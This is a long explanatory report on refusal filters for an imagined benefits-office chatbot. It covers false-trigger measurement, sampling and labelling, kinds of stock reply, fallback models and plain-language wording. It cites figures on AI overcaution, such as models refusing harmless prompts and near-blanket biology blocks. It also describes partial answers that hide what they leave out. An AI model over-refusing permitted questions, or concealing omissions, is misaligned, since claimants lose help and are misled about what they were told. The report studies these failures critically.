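Laboratories have published some figures from live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a set of filters for Anthropic's Claude that block attempts to extract dangerous information. The researchers chose settings that added at most 5 percentage points of false positives on OR-Bench and 0.5 points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude's users, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 points, or 19 more refusals.

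Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement adds that this rise was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it, but the same rise at the benefits office would block 380 more questions a month. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the refusal rate and the amount of computing required limited the earlier system's use in practice. The newer system refuses 0.05% of live traffic. At that rate, the office would block 50 questions a month instead of 2,440. Both figures count all refusals, including any that were correct, so the false-trigger rates may be lower.

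Figures for other filters are higher and harder to compare. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that, in early data from Anthropic, the filters on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many questions. If each question had an independent 0.5% chance of setting off the filter, about 4.9% of ten-question sessions would include at least one block.

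The measured rate also depends on how an error is defined. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) calls Fable 5's safeguards "deliberately conservative" and lists laboratory methods among the biology topics they block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defines a false positive as a filter reacting to content outside the topics it is meant to cover. By that definition, blocking a student's harmless question about a covered laboratory method is not a false positive, although it is a mistake from the student's point of view.

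### Measuring a live service

An operator has to measure its own false-trigger rate, starting with the log. For each question, the log should hold the conversation so far, the passages the search found, the draft, the check's result and the reason for any block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's checks also read files, memory and web results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Someone who sees only the question can't judge such a block. These records contain claimants' personal details, so the office should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

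The next step is to sample blocked and passed answers separately, because a random sample of 2,400 answers from a month's traffic would include only about 59 blocked ones. The office could draw 400 at random from the 2,440 blocked answers and 2,000 from the 97,560 that passed. It should include enough Spanish answers to report their results separately, since refusal rates can differ by language.

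Two caseworkers then label each draft independently, without knowing whether the check blocked it. They record whether the draft was correct and whether it could have harmed the claimant. In XSTest, Röttger and colleagues labelled every response twice, agreed on 94% to 98% of responses depending on the model, and settled the rest by discussion. The labellers need to know the subject. Cui and colleagues found that human workers judged prompts less well than their panel of models did, because the workers often lacked specialist knowledge.

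Automatic labelling is cheaper, but the labels can be badly wrong. In XSTest, a program that looked for typical refusal phrases counted a helpful reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry". In a follow-up test for RefusalBench, one of the three AI judges used by Weidener and colleagues labelled 58% of the responses it was given as having no real content. When the researchers read those responses, they found long technical answers. If the office uses a model to label more answers than its caseworkers can read, it should first compare the model's labels with theirs.

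Suppose the caseworkers find that 326 of the 400 blocked drafts were harmless and that one of the 2,000 passed drafts was unsafe. Scaling these results up to the whole month gives the following estimates, with 95% Wilson intervals as the ranges. Weidener and colleagues chose this type of interval because it stays reliable when a rate is close to 0 or 100%.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
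| Share of blocked drafts that were harmless | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Share of harmless questions blocked | 2.0% | 1.9% to 2.1% |
| Share of unsafe questions caught | 90% | 62% to 98% |

Four hundred labels are enough to estimate the rate of false triggers precisely, but 2,000 are far too few to do the same for misses. The last interval is so wide because it depends on a single unsafe draft, and it would be even wider if it included the uncertainty about how many unsafe drafts the check had blocked. An office that reported only "90% caught" would hide this uncertainty.

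One remedy is to sample more heavily from drafts that only just passed the check, where misses are more likely, and give each of those drafts a smaller weight in the total. Another is to run the check on questions that experts have already judged unsafe, though these may be easier or harder to catch than the ones users send.

The office should repeat the exercise whenever it or its supplier changes the model or the filter, because behaviour can change abruptly. In RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were statistically indistinguishable, but refusals of the harmless prompts rose from 33.3% with 4.6 to 76.6% with 4.7. The refusal rate for the highest-risk prompts was already 100%, so it could not improve. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals gave the same kind of reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a few standard texts. The change may therefore have come from a filter around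 the model, but a customer could not have known whether it did.

Before switching models, the office can save work by reusing questions whose drafts the caseworkers already found harmless. It can run the drafting and checking steps on them again and read any new draft that the check blocks. Because the questions are the same, even a small change is easy to see. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 23 of the 141 prompts went from mostly answered to mostly refused, and none went the other way. A public benchmark can provide an extra warning, but as Röttger and colleagues note of their own, a good score doesn't prove the absence of the specific weaknesses that a poor score would reveal. The office still needs a fresh sample after the switch, because last year's questions won't include any about this year's rules.

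## Choosing what a blocked user sees instead

The rule for withholding an answer takes the value of the stock reply, D, as given, but an office can raise D by choosing a better reply. The six main options are listed here from least to most informative. The examples respond to the claimant who asked, "My hours at work were cut. Will my food benefit go up?"

| Option | What the claimant reads |
|---|---|
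| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that request." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't answer because I couldn't confirm my answer in the office's guidance." |
| Redirection | "I can't answer that. Please see our page on reporting a change." |
| Template with details filled in | "Your question seems to be about a change in income. I couldn't confirm my answer. You can report the change here, or call this number about your own case." |
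| Partial compliance | "A fall in income can raise a food benefit. I can't work out your new amount." |
| More restricted model | A passage on changes in income, copied word for word from the office's guidance |

Staff can approve every word of the first four in advance. A model writes the partial answer and picks the passage to copy, so both can mislead a claimant about benefits in ways a bare refusal can't.

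### Bare refusal

A bare refusal is one sentence that the software shows after every block. It takes very little effort to write, translate or review, and attackers can't learn from it which check stopped them, but neither can honest claimants. The block may have happened because the topic is off limits, the question contained a phone number or the check timed out. A claimant who doesn't know the reason can't tell whether to give up, rephrase the question or try again in five minutes.

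Wester and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of denial: brief with no reason, factual, opinionated and diverting. They ran two studies, one on requests the model was technically unable to meet and one on requests its policies ruled out. Participants found the brief denial significantly more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

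In a larger experiment, reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the US rated 3,840 replies. Each participant sent two prewritten questions to each of four chatbots. The questions sounded neutral, but the researchers assigned a good or bad motive for asking them. Someone asking for classic jokes, for instance, had to imagine either compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people with. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, and each was a full answer, a direct refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection or a partial answer. On seven-point scales, direct refusals scored lowest, particularly on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again. The motive made almost no difference to the ratings overall.

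Most newer models no longer refuse without giving a reason. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. Only 23% gave no reason, and such bare refusals were the norm only for GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. In another 2% of cases, a safety filter stopped the request and returned an error, which Li and colleagues describe as in some ways a "maximally bare refusal". A one-line stock reply is not much better than an error, and people used to the model's own explanations may notice the difference.

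### Refusal with a reason

The check that blocks an answer usually returns a category or an error code, which the software can use to pick from a short list of approved reasons. The most useful reasons include what the claimant should do next.

| Cause of the block | Reply |
|---|---|
| Phone number in the question | "Please remove the phone number and send your question again." |
| Check timed out | "The assistant is busy. Please try again in a few minutes." |
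| Weak support in the guidance | "I couldn't confirm my answer in the office's guidance." |
| Banned topic | "I can't give advice about medicines. A pharmacist can." |

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how much it helps to give a reason for a refusal. They showed 599 US adults 18 general-knowledge questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with prepared replies that appeared as if an AI were typing them. Some replies were true, some were deliberately false, and some were refusals saying that the system was unable to answer. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two and two groups saw four. In one group of each pair, the refusals came with a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

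| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly raised the score when there were two refusals, although 1.91 is still poor. With four refusals, the rise was small enough to be due to chance. The two rises differed significantly, so reasons seem to help less when refusals are more frequent.

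Repetition may be part of the explanation. People who saw two refusals read each reason once, while people who saw four read each reason twice. A stock reply has the same weakness, because its wording never changes.

The benefits office's filter blocks about 2.4% of questions, far below either rate in the experiment, but the blocks won't be spread evenly across conversations. A claimant whose question about insulin coverage is blocked will probably rephrase it, mention insulin again and get the same reply. The software could count the blocks in each conversation and, after the second, offer another way to get help, such as talking to a person.

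Nahar and colleagues tested only reasons about missing or conflicting information. After a false trigger, giving a reason about harm also means accusing someone who did nothing wrong. In 70% of the refusals that Li and colleagues sorted, the model gave an ethical reason, such as that the request was harmful or illegal, though in their study the requests were in fact harmful. An apology may not soften the accusation. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, finds that chatbot refusals tend to begin apologetically and then make the matter sound more serious. If about four in five blocked questions are harmless, as in the invented office, the reason should concern the assistant's limits ("I can't give advice about medicines") and not the claimant's conduct. Only 6% of the refusals in Li and colleagues' study cited the system's own rules in this way.

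The reason a reply gives also has to be true. "I couldn't find enough information" might satisfy people, but it is false if a violence filter blocked a well-supported answer. It could also convince the claimant that the office has no guidance on the subject. But precise reasons help attackers adjust their next attempt. To avoid this, the reply can name the subject without naming the filter or its threshold.

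### What satisfaction can't settle

All three experiments measured people's opinions of the replies. An office that used such ratings to decide when to block would make serious mistakes.

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Their satisfaction with true answers was about 0.75 points higher than with false ones and, judging from the reported averages, about 2.3 points higher than with refusals. If satisfaction is the only measure of value, then V − D is 2.3 and V + H is 0.75, and the rule gives a threshold of about 300%. The chance that an answer is wrong can't exceed 100%, so the service would never withhold an answer.

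The ratings in Zheng and colleagues' study are also a poor guide to safety. Participants preferred full answers even when playing someone with a malicious motive. When the chatbot refused, participants assigned malicious motives reacted more negatively than those assigned harmless ones, so some of the worst ratings may come from correct refusals.

But Nahar and colleagues also asked people at the end of the session to rate the system as a whole on 13 items, including competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and the five groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Only people who strongly disliked uncertainty gave a higher rating to the system that never refused, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. An office could therefore conclude from an exit survey that its stock replies had no drawbacks, even though asking after each reply could lead it to abolish them.

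People rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

Ratings are more useful for choosing between replies that are equally safe. Once the office has decided to block an answer about medicines, it makes sense to show the least frustrating reply that is true.

### Redirection

In a redirection, the assistant declines the question and sends the claimant somewhere else. The evidence on this looks mixed. Participants in Wester and colleagues' study liked the diverting style, but in Zheng and colleagues' study redirection did slightly worse than a refusal with a reason, though better than a direct refusal. The results may differ because the studies tested different kinds of redirection. Zheng and colleagues' version offered general resources on a related, safer topic, which moves the user away from the question, whereas a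 benefits office can usually link to the page that answers it.

Li and colleagues distinguish between offering an alternative and supplying one. In their sample, 55% of refusals offered help with something else, and 39% contained substantive alternative information or guidance. "I can answer questions about other topics" is only an offer, and it doesn't help a claimant who has a question about food benefits.

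Redirection is easy to set up, but someone has to keep the links and phone numbers current. It fails when the page doesn't cover the claimant's situation, the phone line is closed, or its recorded message sends callers back to the assistant. To estimate how often it works, a caseworker could follow the redirection for 50 recently blocked questions. If 30 lead to an answer, D is probably below 0.6, because claimants will have more trouble than a caseworker does. A person in crisis needs a different kind of referral.

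### Templates with details filled in

By the time a check blocks a draft, the system has already sorted the question and searched the guidance. The software can use those results to fill gaps in an approved text with details such as the topic, the link and the right phone line. Each detail comes from a list that staff have approved, not from the draft or the claimant's own words, so the reply can't repeat a mistake in the draft or echo private details.

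A lawyer can still review every possible reply. Twelve topics, four reasons and two languages produce 96 replies, and reviewing them takes longer than a morning. The office also needs its own software to assemble the text, because a preset message like AWS's is the same for every blocked answer.

None of the three experiments tested a filled-in template. A template combines a reason with a specific redirection, but its main weakness is that the system may choose the wrong topic. Suppose a generic referral is worth 0.2 to the claimant, a template with the right topic is worth 0.5, and one with the wrong topic is worth −0.3 because it sends them to the wrong form. If the topic is right 90% of the time, the template is worth 0.42 on average, about twice as much as the referral. The two are equal when the topic is right 62.5% of the time, so a template is a good choice even with a mediocre sorting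 model, as long as a wrong topic does no more harm than assumed here.

Naming the topic in the reply limits the harm when the model sorts a question wrongly. A claimant who asks about an appeal and reads "Your question seems to be about a change in income" can see that the software got the topic wrong. If the sorting model has low confidence, the software can show the generic referral instead.

A stock reply with a gap for the topic works in English, but in Spanish the words around the gap may have to change with the noun's gender and number. It is safer to write a whole sentence for each topic in each language and have the software choose among them.

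### Partial compliance

A partially compliant reply gives general information but leaves out the risky detail. On a dangerous topic, that is whatever would help someone do harm. For the benefits office, it is usually the part most likely to be wrong, such as an amount, a date or a verdict on eligibility.

Of the four alternatives to a full answer, Zheng and colleagues' participants disliked a partial answer least. Every alternative lowered people's positive ratings compared with a full answer, but a partial answer lowered them by less than half as much as a direct refusal. The headline finding, that partial compliance cuts negative perceptions by over half, refers to this smaller drop in ratings, not to the number of people who were unhappy.

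The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested rarely gave partially compliant replies, especially to users with malicious motives. Training may be part of the reason. Developers use reward models to score replies during training, and the six that Zheng and colleagues examined often ranked partial compliance last.

OpenAI has trained models to do something similar, which it calls safe completion, by judging their replies instead of the requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with judging requests by comparing two that ask for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to judge whether a request was acceptable, fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

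The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples written with OpenAI's safety policy at hand. They teach it to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. In the second stage, the model writes replies, and two reward models score each one from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h). The reward is

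r = h × s

If an answer's score is its safety (s) multiplied by its helpfulness (h), a dangerous answer with s = 0 scores 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might be perfectly safe but have a helpfulness of only 0.1, so it scores 0.1. A safe general answer with h = 0.6 scores 0.6. But an answer with h = 0.9 and a slight policy violation, s = 0.8, scores 0.72, which is higher than the safe general answer. A service that can't accept slight violations therefore also needs a separate check with a fixed limit.

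Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared old and new training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5, which had the new training, gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones. Because the two models differ in many other ways, the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their training. They had three to five people judge each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts, most of which related to illicit behaviour.

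| Comparison | Rated safe, old training | Rated safe, new training | Judged more helpful, old | Judged more helpful, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching versions | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

Unsafe replies also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But in the matched comparison, the new training made the model slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

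Researchers have since continued in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and safer alternatives. Partial answers are still rare by some definitions. Li and colleagues found them in only 4% of replies to harmful prompts, but they counted only replies that gave a recognisable part of what the user had asked for, and put refusals followed by safer information in a different category.

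### Whether partial answers are useful

A partial answer can be worthless even when it isn't a refusal. In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on health questions that sound risky but should be safe to answer. The benchmark has 31,920 such questions, including a hard set of about 1,000 that at least ten models refused. They also measured safe completion for five models on the hard set. Another model, Grok 4, sorted the replies into those with no value, only safety education, a partial answer or a full answer. The last two counted as safe completions.

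Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused 0.1% of the hard questions and had a safe-completion rate of about 70%. Meditron-7B, a medical model, refused only 6.9%, but fewer than 10% of its replies were safe completions. An office that counted only refusals would rate the two models as nearly equal.

GPT-5 refused 66.8% of the hard questions, despite its safe-completion training. That figure probably understates how helpful it was, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. In its reply about fireworks, for example, GPT-5 first apologises and says it can't help with detailed instructions, then suggests safety standards, manufacturers' data and a checklist for suppliers. A phrase search would probably count that reply as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues also place GPT-5 among the models with high safe-completion rates, so many of its replies may have counted as both refusals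 and safe completions.

The benchmark leaves the quality of partial answers uncertain. Zhang and colleagues define a safe completion as one that acknowledges the risks and gives substantive, accurate information, but their score counts partial and full answers together. Some of the questions labelled harmless also may not be harmless. One asks how to present the colours of a skin lesion so that they support an "illusory" story about pigment cells. Fifteen models refused it, perhaps rightly. The questions are all in English, and the models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, now have successors.

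The benefits office can't retrain a commercial model, but it can ask for a second draft. When the first draft fails the check, the software sends the question back with an instruction to explain the general rule and leave out amounts, dates and verdicts. The new draft then goes through the check too. This adds two model calls and a few seconds, and it loses the main advantage of a stock reply, which is that someone has read it beforehand.

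The rule for withholding determines how reliable the second draft has to be. Suppose the draft is worth 0.6 to the claimant when it is right and does the usual harm of 9 when it is wrong. It beats a generic referral worth 0.2 only if its chance of being wrong is below about 4%, and it beats the filled-in template worth 0.42 only if that chance is below about 2%. An office with good templates therefore has less reason to risk a partial answer.

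### When a partial answer hides what is missing

The partial answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment contained no refusal wording. They define such a reply as one that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and say that it creates an illusion of compliance. One could object that the reply misleads people, because someone who doesn't know that something is missing won't look for it.

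Suppose a claimant asks how to appeal. The first draft includes a deadline that the check can't confirm, so the second draft leaves it out: "You can appeal by filling in the form on our website." This is true, but the claimant may still miss the deadline. Some of the voting answers in the June 2026 test had the same fault. A model that partially complies without disclosing it can produce answers like these on purpose.

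User ratings can't be relied on to reveal when a reply hides a refusal. Participants also rated how open the model was about its decisions. A partial answer lowered this rating less than half as much as a direct refusal did, even though only the direct refusal stated that the model was refusing.

Concealment is somewhat justified when the person asking is dangerous. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison has no right to know which step is missing, and telling them shows them where the boundary is. But this argument holds only if nearly everyone who gets the reply is dangerous, and most of the office's blocked questions are harmless.

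When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. Researchers and developers began objecting within hours, and Anthropic soon gave up the secrecy (Fortune, 2026). Under the new policy, flagged requests would visibly go to a weaker model, and developers would receive a reason, according to a follow-up by Fortune (2026). Some critics, including Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected to the limit itself.

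*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered them. A benefits claimant would be even less likely to spot a hidden limit.

Saying what is missing doesn't seem to ruin a partial answer. GPT-5's reply about fireworks lists the details it leaves out, and reviewers in Yuan and colleagues' study generally preferred GPT-5's replies to o3's. But the study didn't compare the same partial answer with and without the disclosure, so some of the advantage Zheng and colleagues found may depend on concealment. The office could run that comparison itself by adding to one version, "I've left out the deadline because I couldn't confirm it. Please check it here." It should then ask claimants how satisfied they are and whether they know they have a date to look up. If the disclosure lowers satisfaction but more people check the deadline,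 the office should keep it.

### An answer from a more restricted model

A service can have a less dangerous model answer a blocked question instead of showing a fixed text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered when Fable 5's filters flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a rival model. Anthropic told users about each switch and called the result "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

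A weaker model is safer here because the danger comes from the stronger model's ability. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere, and that the fallback model can't help them as much. A good fallback also raises D, which makes it reasonable to block more often. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked to release the model weeks or months sooner, so the weaker model also handled many everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

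Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June after a US government export-control directive, but had restored it by August. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, explains the current process. Claude reruns a blocked biology or chemistry request on Opus 5 and a blocked cybersecurity request on Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request can set off the filter again if it is still in the conversation. Users can turn switching off, in which case a block pauses the conversation.

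An office that builds its assistant on Anthropic's developer interface has to set up a fallback itself. Until it does, a blocked request returns an ordinary success code with a reason for stopping. Software that checks only for error codes could mistake that for an answer and show the claimant a blank space. The office pays separately for the fallback answer and, for some types of block, for the refused request too.

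For most benefits questions, a weaker model is the wrong kind of restriction because the main danger is a mistake, and a weaker model will probably make more of them. The office could instead use a model that only selects passages from the published guidance, while ordinary software copies the text to the screen. This system can't invent a rule or miscalculate a payment, but it can still pick the wrong passage, or one with an exception that the claimant overlooks. It also can't explain how a rule applies to someone whose working hours have just changed.

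Any of these more ambitious replies can fail. The search may find no relevant passage, the second draft may fail the check, and the fallback model may have filters of its own. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes, for instance, that Opus 5 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The office therefore needs a fixed text that works when no model is available, and thousands of people may have to rely on it on the morning of a late payment.

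## Writing a stock reply that people understand

When no model is available to explain a stock reply, claimants have to make sense of it on their own. A lawyer has probably approved it, but it can still fail to tell claimants what to do next, because lawyers look for sentences that someone could use against the office.

### Why approved text is hard to read

US jury instructions show how stock wording can end up hard to understand. Practising lawyers and judges draft them from statutes and court decisions (The Jury Expert, 2015), but most jurors who apply them have no legal training. According to *Toward Understandable Jury Instructions*, drafters of standard instructions concentrated on eliminating legal error and gave little serious attention to simpler language.

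Some organisations also gain from being hard to understand. *The Elusive Pursuit of Comprehensibility* (2020), by the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar in The Regulatory Review, summarises a book that blames unreadable consumer notices on the firms that write them. Long, confusing language usually protects those firms from liability and hides unflattering facts. A benefits office has less to hide, but its reviewers still have more reason to keep a caveat than to delete it. A lawyer's deletion looks like a mistake if a claimant later sues, but nobody hears about the claimants who stop reading because a caveat was left in.

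The legal wording quoted near the start, "Information provided herein is general in nature and does not constitute a determination of eligibility," is a typical result. The claimant has to work out that a "determination" is a decision. The sentence is also slightly absurd as a stock reply, because the reply gives no information to warn about.

### How well adults read

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tested adults aged 16 to 65 for its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives the average share of adults at each reading level.

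| Literacy level | Share of adults | What they can typically read |
|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | 9% | Single sentences and short, simple paragraphs |
| Level 1 | 17% | One page, if the question points clearly to the information |
| Level 2 | 31% | Longer texts and simple websites, with some distracting information |
| Level 3 or above | 43% | Long or dense texts |

About a quarter of adults are therefore at Level 1 or below. If the office's claimants matched the average, about 630 of the 2,440 stock replies it shows each month would go to these readers. The test texts for people below Level 1 contain no menus, links or tabs, so a reply that is only a menu of topics may be too hard for roughly one adult in eleven.

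The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of adults on average are at Level 1 or below in either literacy or numeracy. In the United States the share is 37%, and it has risen significantly over the past decade. These adults typically struggle to understand simple instructions and fill in basic forms, which is most of what a benefits office asks people to do.

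The share among the office's own claimants could be higher. Three in ten adults with low skills are outside the labour market, compared with two in ten of those with medium skills, so they are more likely to need benefits. The survey also leaves out people over 65, and its oldest group, aged 55 to 65, read less well than younger adults. But people who find reading and writing difficult may avoid a service that requires typing. The office would have to test some of its own claimants to find out.

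### What a readability formula measures

Many organisations check their writing with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The result depends only on the length of the sentences and the length of the words. Suppose the office's lawyers have approved this stock reply:

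"We can't answer your question right now. The information here is general and doesn't decide whether you are eligible. You can contact the appropriate department for help with your own situation."

It has 40 words, three sentences and 84 syllables, so the grade is 0.39 × 13.3 + 11.8 × 2.1 − 15.59, or 14.4. That is about the second year of university. A writer at the office suggests this instead:

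"We can't answer your question here. This is not a decision about your benefits. Call the number on your last letter from us to ask about your case. If the letter gives a deadline, call before that day."

The new version is only two words shorter, but it has four sentences and 51 syllables, which gives a grade of 4.0. Shorter words account for nearly nine of the ten grades it drops. It keeps the lawyers' main point, that the message isn't a decision. At about 200 characters, it also leaves room for a Spanish version within AWS's 500-character limit.

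A colleague then proposes something shorter still: "We can't answer this. Please get in touch with us for help."

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the lawyers | 40 | 3 | 84 | 14.4 |
| Rewritten | 38 | 4 | 51 | 4.0 |
| Shortest | 12 | 2 | 13 | −0.5 |

The shortest version gets the best score on the readability formula, with a reading level below the first year of school. But it leaves out how to get in touch and that a deadline might be running, so a claimant could understand every word and still not know what to do.

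The formula also ignores meaning. If a typist leaves "not" out of the second sentence of the rewritten version, the reply wrongly announces a decision about the claimant's benefits, but its grade is still 4.0. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) says that Flesch-Kincaid and similar measures don't adequately capture nuance, clarity or faithfulness to the facts.

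A low reading grade doesn't guarantee understanding in practice either. The psychologist Richard Rogers asked people in detention to paraphrase the warnings that US police give suspects about their rights. Only 38.5% showed good comprehension of warnings written below a sixth-grade level, compared with 20.5% for warnings at an eighth- to tenth-grade level. The office can use the formula to reject a bad draft, such as the one at grade 14.4, but it needs to test a draft on readers to find out whether it is good.

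### Jury instructions and mortgage forms

Experiments on plain language usually compare an official text with a rewritten one. According to The Jury Expert, the first empirical study of standard jury instructions by researchers in the psychology of language was Charrow and Charrow's in 1979. People called for jury duty listened to recorded instructions and explained each one in their own words. Charrow and Charrow then rewrote the instructions without changing the law in them, and listeners could explain more of the new versions. In later experiments with true-or-false questions, people did significantly worse on instructions that contained passive verbs or took information for granted than on versions without them.

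Two large US tests of mortgage forms give more precise figures. *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007) reports a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) test of 819 recent borrowers in 12 places. Half used the forms that the law then required, half used a three-page prototype, and all answered questions about the costs of two imaginary loans. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later developed its own forms. *Know Before You Owe* (Kleimann Communication Group, 2013) describes a test in which 858 people in 20 places answered questions about either the old forms or the new ones in supervised one-hour sessions.

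| | FTC test | CFPB test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right with the existing forms | 61% | 59% |
| Questions right with the new forms | 80% | 76% |

In both tests, people who might be expected to understand the old forms did almost as badly as everyone else. Borrowers from subprime lenders, which serve people with weaker credit, scored only 2.4 points lower on the old forms than borrowers with good credit. In the CFPB test, the new forms helped people with recent experience of a mortgage about as much as those without it, so plain text is useful to more than just weak readers.

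Lacko and Pappalardo started by asking which costs a borrower most needed to know, not by editing the existing wording. They put those costs on the first page and left out information that was less important or confusing. The office could do the same by listing what a blocked claimant needs before looking at the approved reply. If it had edited the lawyers' three sentences one by one, it would probably have kept the disclaimer and never added the deadline.

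The prototype also replaced vague warnings with definite ones. The old form stated that a borrower "may" have to pay a penalty for repaying early, and about two-thirds of its readers didn't realise that the loan they were looking at had one. The prototype stated whether there was a penalty and how large it was, and the share who recognised it rose by 24 percentage points. Lawyers like "may" because it is never wrong, but a warning in a stock reply such as "Some decisions may be subject to time limits" is just as easy to ignore.

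But clear design doesn't always work. The prototype highlighted any balloon payment, a large sum due at the end of a loan, but 30% of readers still missed it, the same share as with the old forms. The designers presumably thought they had solved that problem, and they learned otherwise only by testing the form.

The size of the gain also depends on the task. In the CFPB test, the new forms raised scores by 24 points when people compared two loans, but by only 10.5 when they read about one. Reading one short message is more like reading about one loan, so the office has little reason to expect the larger gain from a rewritten reply.

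### From understanding to action

The people in the mortgage tests answered questions about imaginary loans, so their scores don't show whether they would have chosen better loans. Similarly, a claimant may be able to explain a stock reply perfectly and still not make the phone call.

A test with real money comes much closer to the office's problem. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) studied a US tax credit for working people on low incomes. The tax authority had identified 35,050 people in California who seemed eligible but hadn't claimed or responded to a first reminder. Bhargava and Manoli varied a second mailing that went to all of them. To claim, people only had to complete and sign a one-page worksheet and post it in a stamped envelope.

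| Mailing | Share who claimed |
|---|---|
| Control | 14% |
| Simplified | 23% |
| Simplified, with the range of possible payments in the headline | 31% |

The simplified mailings had either a cleaner layout or a shorter worksheet that dropped questions about requirements every recipient already met. Among people with dependents, simplification helped low earners most. Some other changes made no difference, including telling people how little time the form took and trying to reduce any stigma around claiming.

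Bhargava and Manoli also surveyed about 3,000 people online to find out why the mailings worked. The successful versions seemed to get more of people's attention and change what they believed about their eligibility and the size of the payment. They didn't change how much effort people expected, which was already low. For the benefits office, this suggests a reply should give claimants a reason to call. "Your payment could go up" may work better than "Calling only takes five minutes", as long as the software has correctly identified the question as one about a fall in income and the statement is true.

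Even among people sent the best mailing, 69% didn't claim money that appeared to be theirs. They had already passed up the credit when they filed their taxes and again after the first reminder, so they were probably harder to persuade than most. A claimant who has just typed a question is at least paying attention. Still, an office shouldn't assume that everyone who understands its reply has got help. If a rewrite raises understanding from 60% to 80% and half of the people who understand the reply then call, the share who call rises from 30% to 40%, and some of those callers will reach a busy line.

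### The case against simplifying

Ben-Shahar and his fellow law professor Carl Schneider doubt that clearer wording achieves much. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandated disclosure, which requires firms and professionals to give people information, regularly fails, and that decades of simplification have brought little progress. They add that attempts to correct for one bias in how people read can set off another.

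Ben-Shahar's explanation, in his essay for The Regulatory Review, is that the decisions are complicated, not just the texts. Choosing a loan or a medical treatment involves many considerations, so a short notice has to leave some out and a full one overwhelms the reader. He adds that many labels do well in laboratory tests but fail to inform anyone in real markets.

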